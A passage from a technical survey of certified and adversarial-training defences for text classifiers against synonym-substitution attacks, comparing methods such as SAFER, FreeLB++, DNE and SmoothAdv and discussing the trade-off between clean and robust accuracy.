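This requirement is hard to meet for long texts. If a review has 103 replaceable words, all open to attack, and every overlap is 99%, the product is 0.355 and the required margin $2q_X$ is 1.29, so even a unanimous vote gets no certificate. If every overlap is 99.9%, the required margin drops to 0.20. SAFER certifies most IMDB reviews with every word open to attack, so most of its overlaps must be 1 or very close to it. An overlap of exactly 1 is common because the words in a chain of synonyms all have the same sampling set when the chain contains no more than *K* words.

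### What happens as the sampling sets grow

Ye and colleagues varied *K* for a text CNN, a small convolutional network, on 1,250 IMDB reviews. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| *K* | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Correct but uncertified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
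| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

Up to *K* = 100, certified accuracy rises by 15.6 points while clean accuracy falls by only 0.4, which is well within sampling error for a test of this size. Past *K* = 100, both accuracies fall. By *K* = 250, clean accuracy has lost another 3.3 points, but the uncertified share has shrunk by only 2.1, so certified accuracy is down by 1.2. That drop is about 15 reviews and could be chance. Between *K* = 250 and *K* = 1000, both accuracies fall by more than 14 points, which is too much to be chance.

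Reducing *K* from 1000 in SAFER could improve both clean and certified accuracy. Larger sampling sets make certificates easier to get, because more of the sets coincide, but they also make the rewordings harder to classify. Only correct predictions count towards certified accuracy, so certified accuracy eventually falls as the sets grow.

A stronger base model also raises both clean and certified accuracy. With BERT, SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%. Ye and colleagues do not report the smoothed BERT's clean accuracy, but it cannot be lower than its certified accuracy, so smoothing lowered clean accuracy by at most about 3.7 points from the undefended model's 91%.

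### Where the accuracy goes

The fall at large *K* comes mostly from lost information. If "cheap" and "inexpensive" have the same sampling set, then "it looks cheap" and "it looks inexpensive" produce the same random rewordings with the same probabilities. The smoothed classifier therefore has to treat the two sentences alike, apart from sampling error. It can no longer use the difference between the two words, just as when synonyms share one vector. SAFER makes the loss worse by sampling uniformly, so it picks a distantly related word as often as a close synonym. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the relatively low certified accuracy of SAFER and WordDP to this uniform sampling.

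Dropping parts of the input can do more harm. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for filters that flag unsafe combinations of text and image. The defence keeps only a random part of the text and of the image. On examples that are unsafe only in combination, the average score for "unsafe" fell too low to certify any example, whatever share the defence kept. Synonym sets keep more of the information, but only if the words in them are really synonyms.

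The word substitutions used in attacks often do not preserve meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS, the attack used against WordDP, had replaced in news stories. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, and 75% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "urge" does not fit in "I highly recommend it". Word vectors produced even fewer synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in GloVe vectors adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. These counts rely on WordNet's strict definition of a synonym, so some of the other neighbours may be acceptable replacements. However, crowdworkers in *BERT is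 Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw its context.

A swap that changes a text's meaning can also change its correct label. A classifier that gives both versions the same label must then get one of them wrong. SAFER also uses adjusted GloVe vectors, and its chains reach beyond a word's direct neighbours, so a sampling set of 100 words probably contains many that are not synonyms. It is a little surprising that clean accuracy held up so well at *K* = 100. Perhaps the verdict appears often enough in long reviews to survive many bad replacements. Ye and colleagues also trained the base model on randomly reworded reviews, which prepares it for such replacements.

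The certificate itself can be at fault when a correct prediction goes uncertified. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under the worst possible attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that some allowed change would turn wrong. Correct but uncertified predictions include both this boundary error and stable predictions that the certificate missed. At *K* = 20 the two add up to 22.89%, and SAFER's results do not show how much belongs to each. Ye and colleagues proved that their bound is the tightest possible from the vote shares alone, because for any given shares there is some base model that an attack could shift by the full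 $q_X$. The actual base model is unlikely to be that one, so some of the uncertified predictions are probably stable. The loose bound lowers clean accuracy only indirectly, because a defender who wants to certify those stable predictions has to raise *K*, and raising it past 100 lowers clean accuracy.

Finally, a network that must also learn altered inputs may have less capacity left for ordinary ones. The clearest evidence comes from images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a small and a larger network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using TRADES, a training loss that Zhang and colleagues based on their split. At the strongest setting, the small network's clean accuracy was 97.54%, compared with 99.20% after ordinary training. The larger network's was 99.59%, compared with 99.51%. The small network also misclassified 2.5%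 of its own training images, which suggests that it lacked the capacity to fit them.

Some losses in clean accuracy come from poor generalisation rather than limited capacity. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, an adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images, while ordinary training reached 93.81% on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy to 85.20%.

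The share of training spent on altered inputs also matters, though perhaps less than expected. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the sampling weight on clean images raised one network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08% to 92.77% and its accuracy under the strongest attack from 43.45% to 44.85%. For a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy under that attack from 48.27% to 46.63%.

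### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Better training or a tighter certificate could, in principle, fix some of these losses. Theorists disagree about whether anything would remain.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability *p*, say 95%. There are also *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η times the label. One weak feature alone is almost useless, but the average of all *d* predicts the label more than 99% of the time if η is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 is enough.

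The attacker may shift every feature by 2η, which here is 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, but it makes the weak ones look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked positive example then looks like a genuine negative one whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy has to label such examples negative. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the clean error is at most δ,

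$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At *p* = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both clean and attacked inputs. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the task.

Synonym swaps can create the same conflict, but only if the attacker can make enough of them. In another invented example, each review has one word that has no listed synonym and matches the label 95% of the time, plus 103 other words with one synonym each. In each synonym pair, positive reviewers choose one form 65% of the time and negative reviewers choose the other 65% of the time, independently of their other choices. A majority vote over the 103 choices gives the correct label for 99.9% of reviews. An attacker who can swap all 103 words can make the vote favour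 either label, so no classifier can exceed 95% under that attack. SAFER, with both forms in each sampling set, would erase the 103 clues and so also get 95% on clean text.

With a limit of five swaps, however, the majority vote is still right about 98% of the time under attack, compared with about 17% with 20 swaps. So in this example, a strict limit on swaps leaves almost no conflict between clean and certified accuracy, but a loss is unavoidable in SAFER's usual setting, where every word is open to attack.

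Zhang and colleagues give a starker example, in which inputs lie on a line and the labels alternate between intervals as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. The best ordinary classifier gets every clean input right and every attacked input wrong. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack.

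Yang and colleagues reply that such examples need classes that touch or overlap, which classes of real images do not. They call a dataset *r*-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2*r* apart. Moving an input by less than *r* then leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right, with or without an attack. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical attacks change each value by at most 0.031. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent. They acknowledge that their measurements cover particular datasets and do not guarantee perfect accuracy on every image from the same source.

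The argument works almost unchanged for synonyms. If the attacker can never turn two texts with different labels into the same sentence, we can give every sentence the attacker can reach the label of its original. The resulting classifier is right on all the original texts and their attacked versions. Long reviews almost certainly meet this condition, because two of them can reach the same sentence only if they have equal length and match word for word, up to synonyms. But the result is rather weak, because the classifier in the proof is a lookup table for texts whose labels are already known and cannot label a new review.

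Separation does not protect SAFER's clean accuracy either. SAFER's sampling sets can group words that no single swap connects, so reviews that are far apart under the attacker's swaps may still have very similar random rewordings at *K* = 1000.

If the classes do overlap, the same input can have different correct labels, so even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. The rate of these mistakes is the Bayes error. Suppose 40 reviewers write only "it looks cheap", and 36 of them dislike the film. Another 60 write only "it looks inexpensive", and 42 of them like it. The best classifier labels the first phrase negative and the second positive, and makes 4 + 18 = 22 mistakes. If the attacker can swap the two words, a certificate requires the same label for both phrases. Of the 100 reviewers, 54 dislike the film and 46 like it, so the best single label is negative, which is wrong for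 46 of them.

The defender can therefore have 78% clean accuracy with no certificates, or 54% clean accuracy with a certificate for every review. Here the exchange is real, and adversarial training cannot remove it. In general, if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the numbers of positive reviews with each phrase and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the numbers of negative ones, merging the phrases never reduces the mistakes:

$$\min(a_1+a_2,\;b_1+b_2)\;\ge\;\min(a_1,b_1)+\min(a_2,b_2).$$

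Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, prove a continuous version of this for images. Requiring robustness amounts to blurring each class over the range of changes an attacker can make, which cannot reduce the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10 with very small attacks, they calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%, while the best method they cite had reached 62.84% by 2023. The 67.49% limit is not firm, because it depends on an unreliable kind of estimate, that of how images are distributed over thousands of pixel values. Against the separation argument, Zhang and Sun point out that photographs lose information and that human annotators did not agree on a single label for more than a third of CIFAR-10 images.

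Labels for text can be just as uncertain. SAFER's certified accuracy with the text CNN was 24.92% on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, probably in part because neighbouring labels overlap. Uncertain labels limit accuracy less when a defence only has to withstand most alterations. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relates the unavoidable error in that case to the unavoidable error when a defence must withstand every alteration within a much smaller range. A certificate against word substitution doesn't benefit from this looser limit, because it has to cover the worst swap, however rare.

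Results from 2026 have not settled whether adversarial training must reduce clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes the trade-off as inherent to adversarial training but cites theoretical work that casts doubt on this, and aims to raise clean and robust accuracy together. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training leaves a simplified transformer with a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

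Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a more hopeful result for classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. If the attacker can move an input by a distance ε, the most robust boundary stays within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. This supports the view that some of the lost accuracy comes from networks that are too simple. However, the result is hard to apply to text. For finite data, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ for inputs with *d* dimensions, which is $10^{20}$ for ten dimensions and ε = 0.1. The bound is also most useful when ε is close to zero, but an attacker who swaps words must change at least one word.

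## What adversarial training does to clean accuracy in text models

Adversarial training's reputation for lowering clean accuracy comes mostly from work on images. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites drops of up to 15% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In text classifiers, adversarial training has often raised clean accuracy, usually by about a point, though some versions have lowered it by five points or more. The effect depends heavily on whether the network trains on shifted word vectors, sentences with real word swaps, or mixtures of synonyms' vectors. None of these methods produces a certificate, so their results show the effect of adversarial training alone.

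### Shifting the word vectors

A network reads a text as a sequence *s* of word vectors. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought adversarial training from images to text by altering those vectors and leaving the words alone. For each training text, the method computes the gradient *g* of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the vectors raises the loss fastest. It then shifts the whole sequence in that direction:

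$$r=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\,\ell(\theta,s,y).$$

The number ρ sets the length of the shift. If a text had only two coordinates and the gradient was (3, 4), a ρ of 1 would give the shift (0.6, 0.8). Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on both *s* and *s* + *r*. (The network could make the shift harmless by learning very long word vectors, so Miyato and colleagues rescale the vectors to prevent this.)

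Shifting a word's vector along the gradient almost always produces a vector that matches no word, because the vocabulary is a set of isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions and the gradient can point in any direction. An attacker who can only type words cannot produce such an input, so Miyato and colleagues proposed their method as a regulariser rather than a defence.

Adversarial training worked well as a regulariser, raising an LSTM's clean accuracy on IMDB from 92.6% to 93.8%, whereas random shifts of the word vectors raised it only to 92.8%. Random shifts are weak because they hardly ever point along the gradient. An average IMDB review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, which makes 61,184 coordinates. With that many coordinates, typically only about 1/250 of a random shift's length is in the gradient's direction.

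Adversarial training also moved words with opposite meanings apart. Ordinary language models give "good" and "bad" similar vectors because the two words fit into the same sentences. "Bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the baseline network, but only the 19th nearest after adversarial training.

Miyato and colleagues also tested virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels because it trains the network to give the shifted text the same scores as the original. With 50,000 extra unlabelled reviews, it raised accuracy on IMDB to 94.1%. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets, it lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 80.9%, while the version with labels raised it to 83.2%. There the variant trained on 7.9 million unlabelled snippets and fewer than 10,000 labelled ones. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the network learned to give stable answers at the expense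 of correct ones.

Later methods take several smaller steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues had used on images, repeats the update

$$r_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert r\rVert\le\rho}\!\left(r_t+a\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right),$$

where *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gradient at the current shift, *a* is the step size, and Π pulls the shift back whenever its length exceeds ρ. PGD training uses only the final shift to adjust the network's weights. FreeLB, the method of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, uses every shift along the way. The calculation that gives the next step also gives the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost, so FreeLB saves those gradients and makes one weight update from their average. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

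### FreeLB++ and a benchmark of defences

FreeLB limited the size of its shifts to a very small ρ, often 0.01, so they stayed close to the original text however many steps it took. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) removed this limit and increased the number of steps, calling the result FreeLB++. Each step has length *a*, so the shift after *t* steps can be about *ta* long, and the number of steps now determines how far the search reaches.

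The benchmark compared FreeLB++ with other defences on BERT under the same attacks. An attack could try 50 synonyms per word and change up to 30% of the words in an AG News story or 10% in an IMDB review. No defence had access to the attacker's synonym list. TextFooler, one of the attacks, replaces words with their neighbours in a word-vector space. SAFER and RanMASK come from the literature on certified defences, but the benchmark measures only their performance under attack. RanMASK hides random words of the input and averages the results. "Data augmentation" means adding attacked sentences to the training set.

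| Training or defence | AG News, clean (%) | AG News, TextFooler (%) | IMDB, clean (%) | IMDB, TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 93.2 | 26.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
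| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |

All three methods that shift word vectors raised clean accuracy on both datasets. FreeLB++ raised it by 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB. These gains are small compared with the eight points that Jia and colleagues' network lost when trained for provable robustness.

Later tests also found gains. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that FreeLB++ with 30 steps raised BERT's clean accuracy from 91.2% to 92.3% on IMDB and from 92.4% to 93.4% on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), some of whom had worked on FreeLB++, measured gains of 0.8 points on AG News and 1.2 on IMDB, but only 0.1 on SST-2. In their tests PGD lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.2%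 to 90.8%, so shifting word vectors does not always improve clean accuracy.

Li and colleagues' headline result for attacked text is that FreeLB++ beat RanMASK, the previous best defence, by 13.6 points under TextFooler on AG News. But simple data augmentation did slightly better than RanMASK in the same table, so FreeLB++ led its best competitor by 12.9 points. FreeLB++ scored lower than RanMASK, 41.8% to 49.5%, under BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions.

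The comparison also excludes randomised defences that count votes. SAFER scored 78.6% under TextFooler when it predicted the most common label among its random copies, as Ye and colleagues designed it to do. The 31.8% in the table comes from averaging the copies' scores instead. Li and colleagues consider the voting version an unfair comparison because changing a single word often leaves the vote counts the same, which gives the attack no information for choosing the next swap. The 78.6% may therefore reflect the attack's limitations more than SAFER's robustness.

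### Training on sentences with real swaps

Training on real sentences is slower because an attack program has to find them. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, built a faster attack, A2T, for this purpose. It ranks a text's words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's vector, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. It then tries synonyms for each word in that order, rejecting those that change the part of speech or move the sentence too far from its original meaning, as measured by a small language model. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

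The network trains on ordinary text for one epoch. Before each of three further epochs, A2T attacks the current network until it has produced altered versions of 20% of the training texts, and these join the original texts in training. The objective adds the two losses with equal weight:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)+\ell(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)\big].$$

A2T could raise clean accuracy when it chose replacement words that were neighbours in word vectors adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms, but it tended to lower accuracy when it used BERT's predictions for a masked word. Those predictions fit the sentence but need not keep its meaning. For example, both "terrible" and "wonderful" fit "the film was ___". If the attack swaps one for the other and training keeps the original label, the model trains on a mislabelled example.

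Zhu, Gu and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. They attacked the SST-2 training sentences with swaps until a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new network only on the altered sentences, with the original labels. The network fit its training data almost perfectly but classified only about 15% of clean test sentences correctly. When they undid only the last swap in each altered sentence and trained again, clean accuracy was about 93%.

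With two labels, guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so a network at 15% has learned to reverse the labels systematically. This is probably because each altered sentence contains more evidence for the wrong label than for the right one, at least as the attacked classifier weighs it. A network trained on such sentences learns to associate that evidence with the opposite label, and therefore misclassifies ordinary sentences. Undoing the last swap removes the problem because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the attacked classifier still labels the sentence before that swap correctly, if only narrowly.

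Zhu, Gu and colleagues call the partly restored sentences "friendly" and the method friendly adversarial data augmentation. In practice people mix altered sentences with clean ones, and then the difference is far smaller. They measured it with and without FreeLB++ on top:

| Sentences added to the SST-2 training set | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy with FreeLB++ (%) | Under attack with FreeLB++ (%) |
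|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 93.4 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 92.2 | 90.9 | 51.5 |
| Friendly | 92.7 | 92.7 | 53.8 |

The test set has 872 sentences. A difference of 0.2 points is two sentences and means nothing. The drop from 93.4% to 90.9% is 22 sentences, which is harder to put down to chance. Adding ordinary adversarial sentences to FreeLB++ therefore probably does cost clean accuracy, and friendly ones avoid most of the loss. They don't clearly improve on FreeLB++ alone, though, except under attack. (The attack here was TextBugger, which mixes word swaps with typing errors.)

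### Mixing the vectors of synonyms

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), one of the defences that Wang and colleagues compared with WordDP, stays closer to real words than FreeLB does, because it trains on mixtures of synonyms' vectors. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, define each mixture as a weighted average:

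$$v=\sum_j\beta_j v_j,\qquad \beta_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\beta_j=1.$$

A mixture might be 60% "found", 30% "discovered" and 10% "noticed". DNE draws the weights $\beta_j$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that sum to one. It then takes three gradient steps that change the weights to raise the loss. These steps alter only the proportions, so the result remains a mixture of the listed words. The network trains on the mixture from every step.

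DNE mixes again when it classifies a new text, making 16 random copies and averaging their scores. As with SAFER and WordDP, an attacker who swaps a word also changes the set of synonyms the defence draws on. Zhou and colleagues therefore include synonyms of synonyms during training, with lower average weights. Leaving them out hardly changed clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under the strongest attack from 75.4% to 30.4%.

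DNE lowered clean accuracy much more on film reviews than on news. A convolutional network fell from 89.9% to 84.4% on IMDB, but only from 91.5% to 91.3% on AG News. An LSTM lost 2.1 points on IMDB and 0.2 on AG News. Blending synonyms probably obscures the verdict of a review more than the topic of a news story. A blend of "shares", "stocks" and "equities" still indicates business, while a blend of "fine", "good" and "great" obscures how enthusiastic the reviewer was.

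Later tests with BERT found drops in clean accuracy of different sizes. On IMDB, Li and colleagues measured a drop of 1.7 points, while Zhu, Gu and colleagues measured 5.1 points. The second group also found a drop of 5.8 points on SST-2, where sentences are short and a single blurred word matters more.

Zhou and colleagues removed the adversarial training from DNE, a randomised defence, by dropping its three gradient steps and keeping the random mixing. Clean accuracy on a validation set of IMDB reviews rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, and accuracy under the strongest attack fell by 34.6 points. In this system, adversarial training therefore made the model much more robust but reduced clean accuracy somewhat, and did not recover the accuracy lost to the random mixing.

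### Why clean accuracy rises or falls

The usual explanation for the gains is regularisation. Adversarial training trains the model to give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each training example, which makes the examples harder to memorise. If that is right, the gains should be largest on small datasets.

FreeLB's results on GLUE partly support the idea that adversarial training helps most when training data is scarce. BERT's score rose by 3.7 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, by 2.4 on CoLA, with 8,500, and by only 0.1 on SST-2, with 67,000. But accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MRPC, which has 3,700 examples, and rose by more than a point on two tasks with over 100,000. The small tasks also have small test sets, so their scores are noisy. On RTE's development set of 277 examples, the 2.5 points that FreeLB added to RoBERTa's score amount to seven examples.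 Regularisation seems to explain some of the gains, but the amount of training data doesn't reliably predict which tasks will benefit.

The best size of alteration is smaller for clean text than for attacked text. Li and colleagues varied the number of steps in FreeLB++ and found that clean accuracy peaked at five steps and accuracy under attack at 30. Varying the limit ρ gave a similar result for FreeLB. With ρ = 0.1, clean accuracy was 95.5% and accuracy under TextFooler was 36.1%. Without the limit, they were 94.9% and 45.8%. Li and colleagues write that both accuracies grow with ρ, but their own FreeLB figures contradict this for clean accuracy.

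Too many steps can erase the whole gain in clean accuracy. On SST-2, Zhu, Gu and colleagues measured 93.4% with 30 steps but 92.0% with 50, which is slightly below ordinary training. They suggest that with too many steps the altered inputs lie too far on the wrong side of the class boundary, as in their experiment with the 15% result. On the longer IMDB reviews, 50 steps did no harm.

Accuracy may also fall because swapping words can change the correct label. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues shifted word vectors instead, partly because they saw no reliable way to swap words and keep the label without asking human judges. Yoo and Qi's poor results with words predicted by BERT fit this explanation. Their better results with adjusted word vectors are more surprising, because Chiang and Lee found few true synonyms among the neighbours in such vectors. Most of the wrong words may just be odd, as "urge"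 is for "recommend", and an odd word seldom turns praise into criticism.

Pretraining may also help preserve clean accuracy, because a network that has already learned how words relate from a large amount of text may need less of its capacity to learn the altered inputs. On IMDB, adding attacked reviews to the training set lowered the clean accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' LSTM by 4.0 points, while BERT lost only 0.2 points in Li and colleagues' benchmark. However, the two studies used different attacks, and another of Zhou and colleagues' results conflicts with this explanation. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the same training lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.1 points but raised that of a much smaller model, which had only pre-trained word vectors, by 0.7. None of these studies varied pretraining alone, so its contribution is uncertain.

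### Larger language models

Most of these experiments use a version of BERT, a model from 2018, with about 110 million parameters (adjustable weights). Current language models are far larger, and few studies have measured how adversarial training affects their accuracy on ordinary text.

Making a model larger does not by itself make adversarial training unnecessary. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. The three models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and as far as its authors knew, none had undergone adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as model size increased.

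The best evidence on clean accuracy comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), in which adversarial training usually left performance on unattacked text the same or improved it. The researchers turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training on 20,000 examples per task. The tasks included IMDB reviews and spam detection. In each round of adversarial training, an attack altered more training texts and the model trained on them.

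This is encouraging, but the attack was quite unlike word substitution. It adds a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of the text, chosen to raise the loss, and leaves the original words in place. A classifier can therefore learn to ignore the ending without losing accuracy on clean text. Ignoring a swapped word is harder, because the swap may have removed a word the classifier needs. The added string is also less likely to change the correct label. Two of the tasks are constructed so that it cannot, and Howe and colleagues checked a sample from the others by hand. Their result therefore provides little evidence about how much training against synonym substitution lowers clean accuracy.

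The choice of model may matter more for clean accuracy than the choice of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues measured at least 96.5% accuracy on IMDB for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before any adversarial training. BERT scored 92.1% in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and FreeLB++ raised that to 93.2%. The two studies may not have used the same test reviews, but the gap of more than four points between the models before adversarial training is several times what FreeLB++ added.

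Larger models do need more computation for adversarial training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia results and estimated how much computation it takes to bring the attack's success rate below 10%. This amount grew in proportion to $N^{0.60}$, where *N* is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would thus need about four times as much computation for adversarial training. It would need about ten times as much for pretraining, because Pythia models of all sizes are trained on the same amount of text. Adversarial training therefore takes less computation relative to pretraining as the models grow.

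## Where adversarial training fits inside a randomised certificate

Any of these training methods can supply the base model for a randomised certificate, because the certificate's proof assumes nothing about how the model was trained. Zhang and colleagues allow any trained text classifier as the base model in Text-CRS, and Ye and colleagues stress that SAFER needs only the model's outputs on reworded texts. Adversarial training therefore doesn't affect whether a certificate is sound. The guarantees below still hold for WordDP only when the original and attacked sentences share a candidate set, as its proof requires.

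### What a higher average changes

Training affects clean and certified accuracy only through the averaged scores $g_i(x)$. With two classes, a smoothed classifier labels a review correctly if the correct label's average score is above 0.5. At ε = 1, WordDP certifies that label if the average is above 0.881, or above 0.928 when it is estimated from 1,000 samples at 95% confidence.

Suppose a review's average is 0.85, which is enough for a correct label but not for a certificate. If adversarial training raises the average to 0.95, the review gets a certificate. Certified accuracy rises, and clean accuracy stays the same because the label was already correct.

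Adversarial training raises clean accuracy only when it moves a review's average score for the correct label above 0.5. Suppose the base model gives four rewordings of a negative review scores of 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 for "negative". The average is 0.45, so the smoothed classifier gets the review wrong. The two low-scoring rewordings might both have "quiet" in place of "dull". If training on such swaps raises their scores to 0.50 and 0.40, the average becomes 0.55 and the label is correct, but the average is still far too low for a certificate.

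The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's score, favours the second kind of improvement. Raising the score from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by 0.20, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.11. But the loss does not depend on either threshold, and training can also lower a review's average below one of them.

### Three places for the attack

Write $p_y(z)$ for the base model's score for the correct label *y* on sentence *z*, and $z\sim x$ for a random rewording of *x*. The simplest approach is to train the base model adversarially and average its scores afterwards:

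$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S_L(x)}-\log p_y(x')\Big].$$

An attack with *T* gradient steps takes about *T* + 1 runs of the network per training text, counting a forward and a backward pass as one run. The drawback is that the network trains on attacked sentences but receives random rewordings when the certificate is computed.

Another approach is to reword the text at random first and then attack each rewording:

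$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim x}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z)}-\log p_y(z')\Big],$$

where *B*(*z*) contains the sentences within a few swaps of *z*. With *m* rewordings per text, this takes *m*(*T* + 1) runs.

The attack can also target the average itself:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S_L(x)}-\log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim x'}\,p_y(z)\Big].$$

Estimating the average takes *m* runs at every step, so each text again needs *m*(*T* + 1) runs. With ten steps and eight rewordings, that is 88, compared with 11 for attacking the base model alone.

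Attacking the average uses the logarithm of the average score, while attacking each rewording separately uses the average of the logarithms. Suppose nine rewordings of a review score 0.97 and a tenth scores 0.01. The average score is 0.874, which gives a loss of 0.13. The average of the ten separate losses is 0.49, and the tenth rewording accounts for 94% of it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that, by Jensen's inequality, the average of the losses is never below the loss of the average. Training on each rewording separately therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the average, but it may focus mostly on one rewording that the model cannot get right, even when the average score is high despite it.

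### SmoothAdv

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, developed the attack on the average for images and called it SmoothAdv. They used the certificate of Cohen and colleagues, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and counts the base model's votes. If the top class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, no change to the image shorter than

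$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

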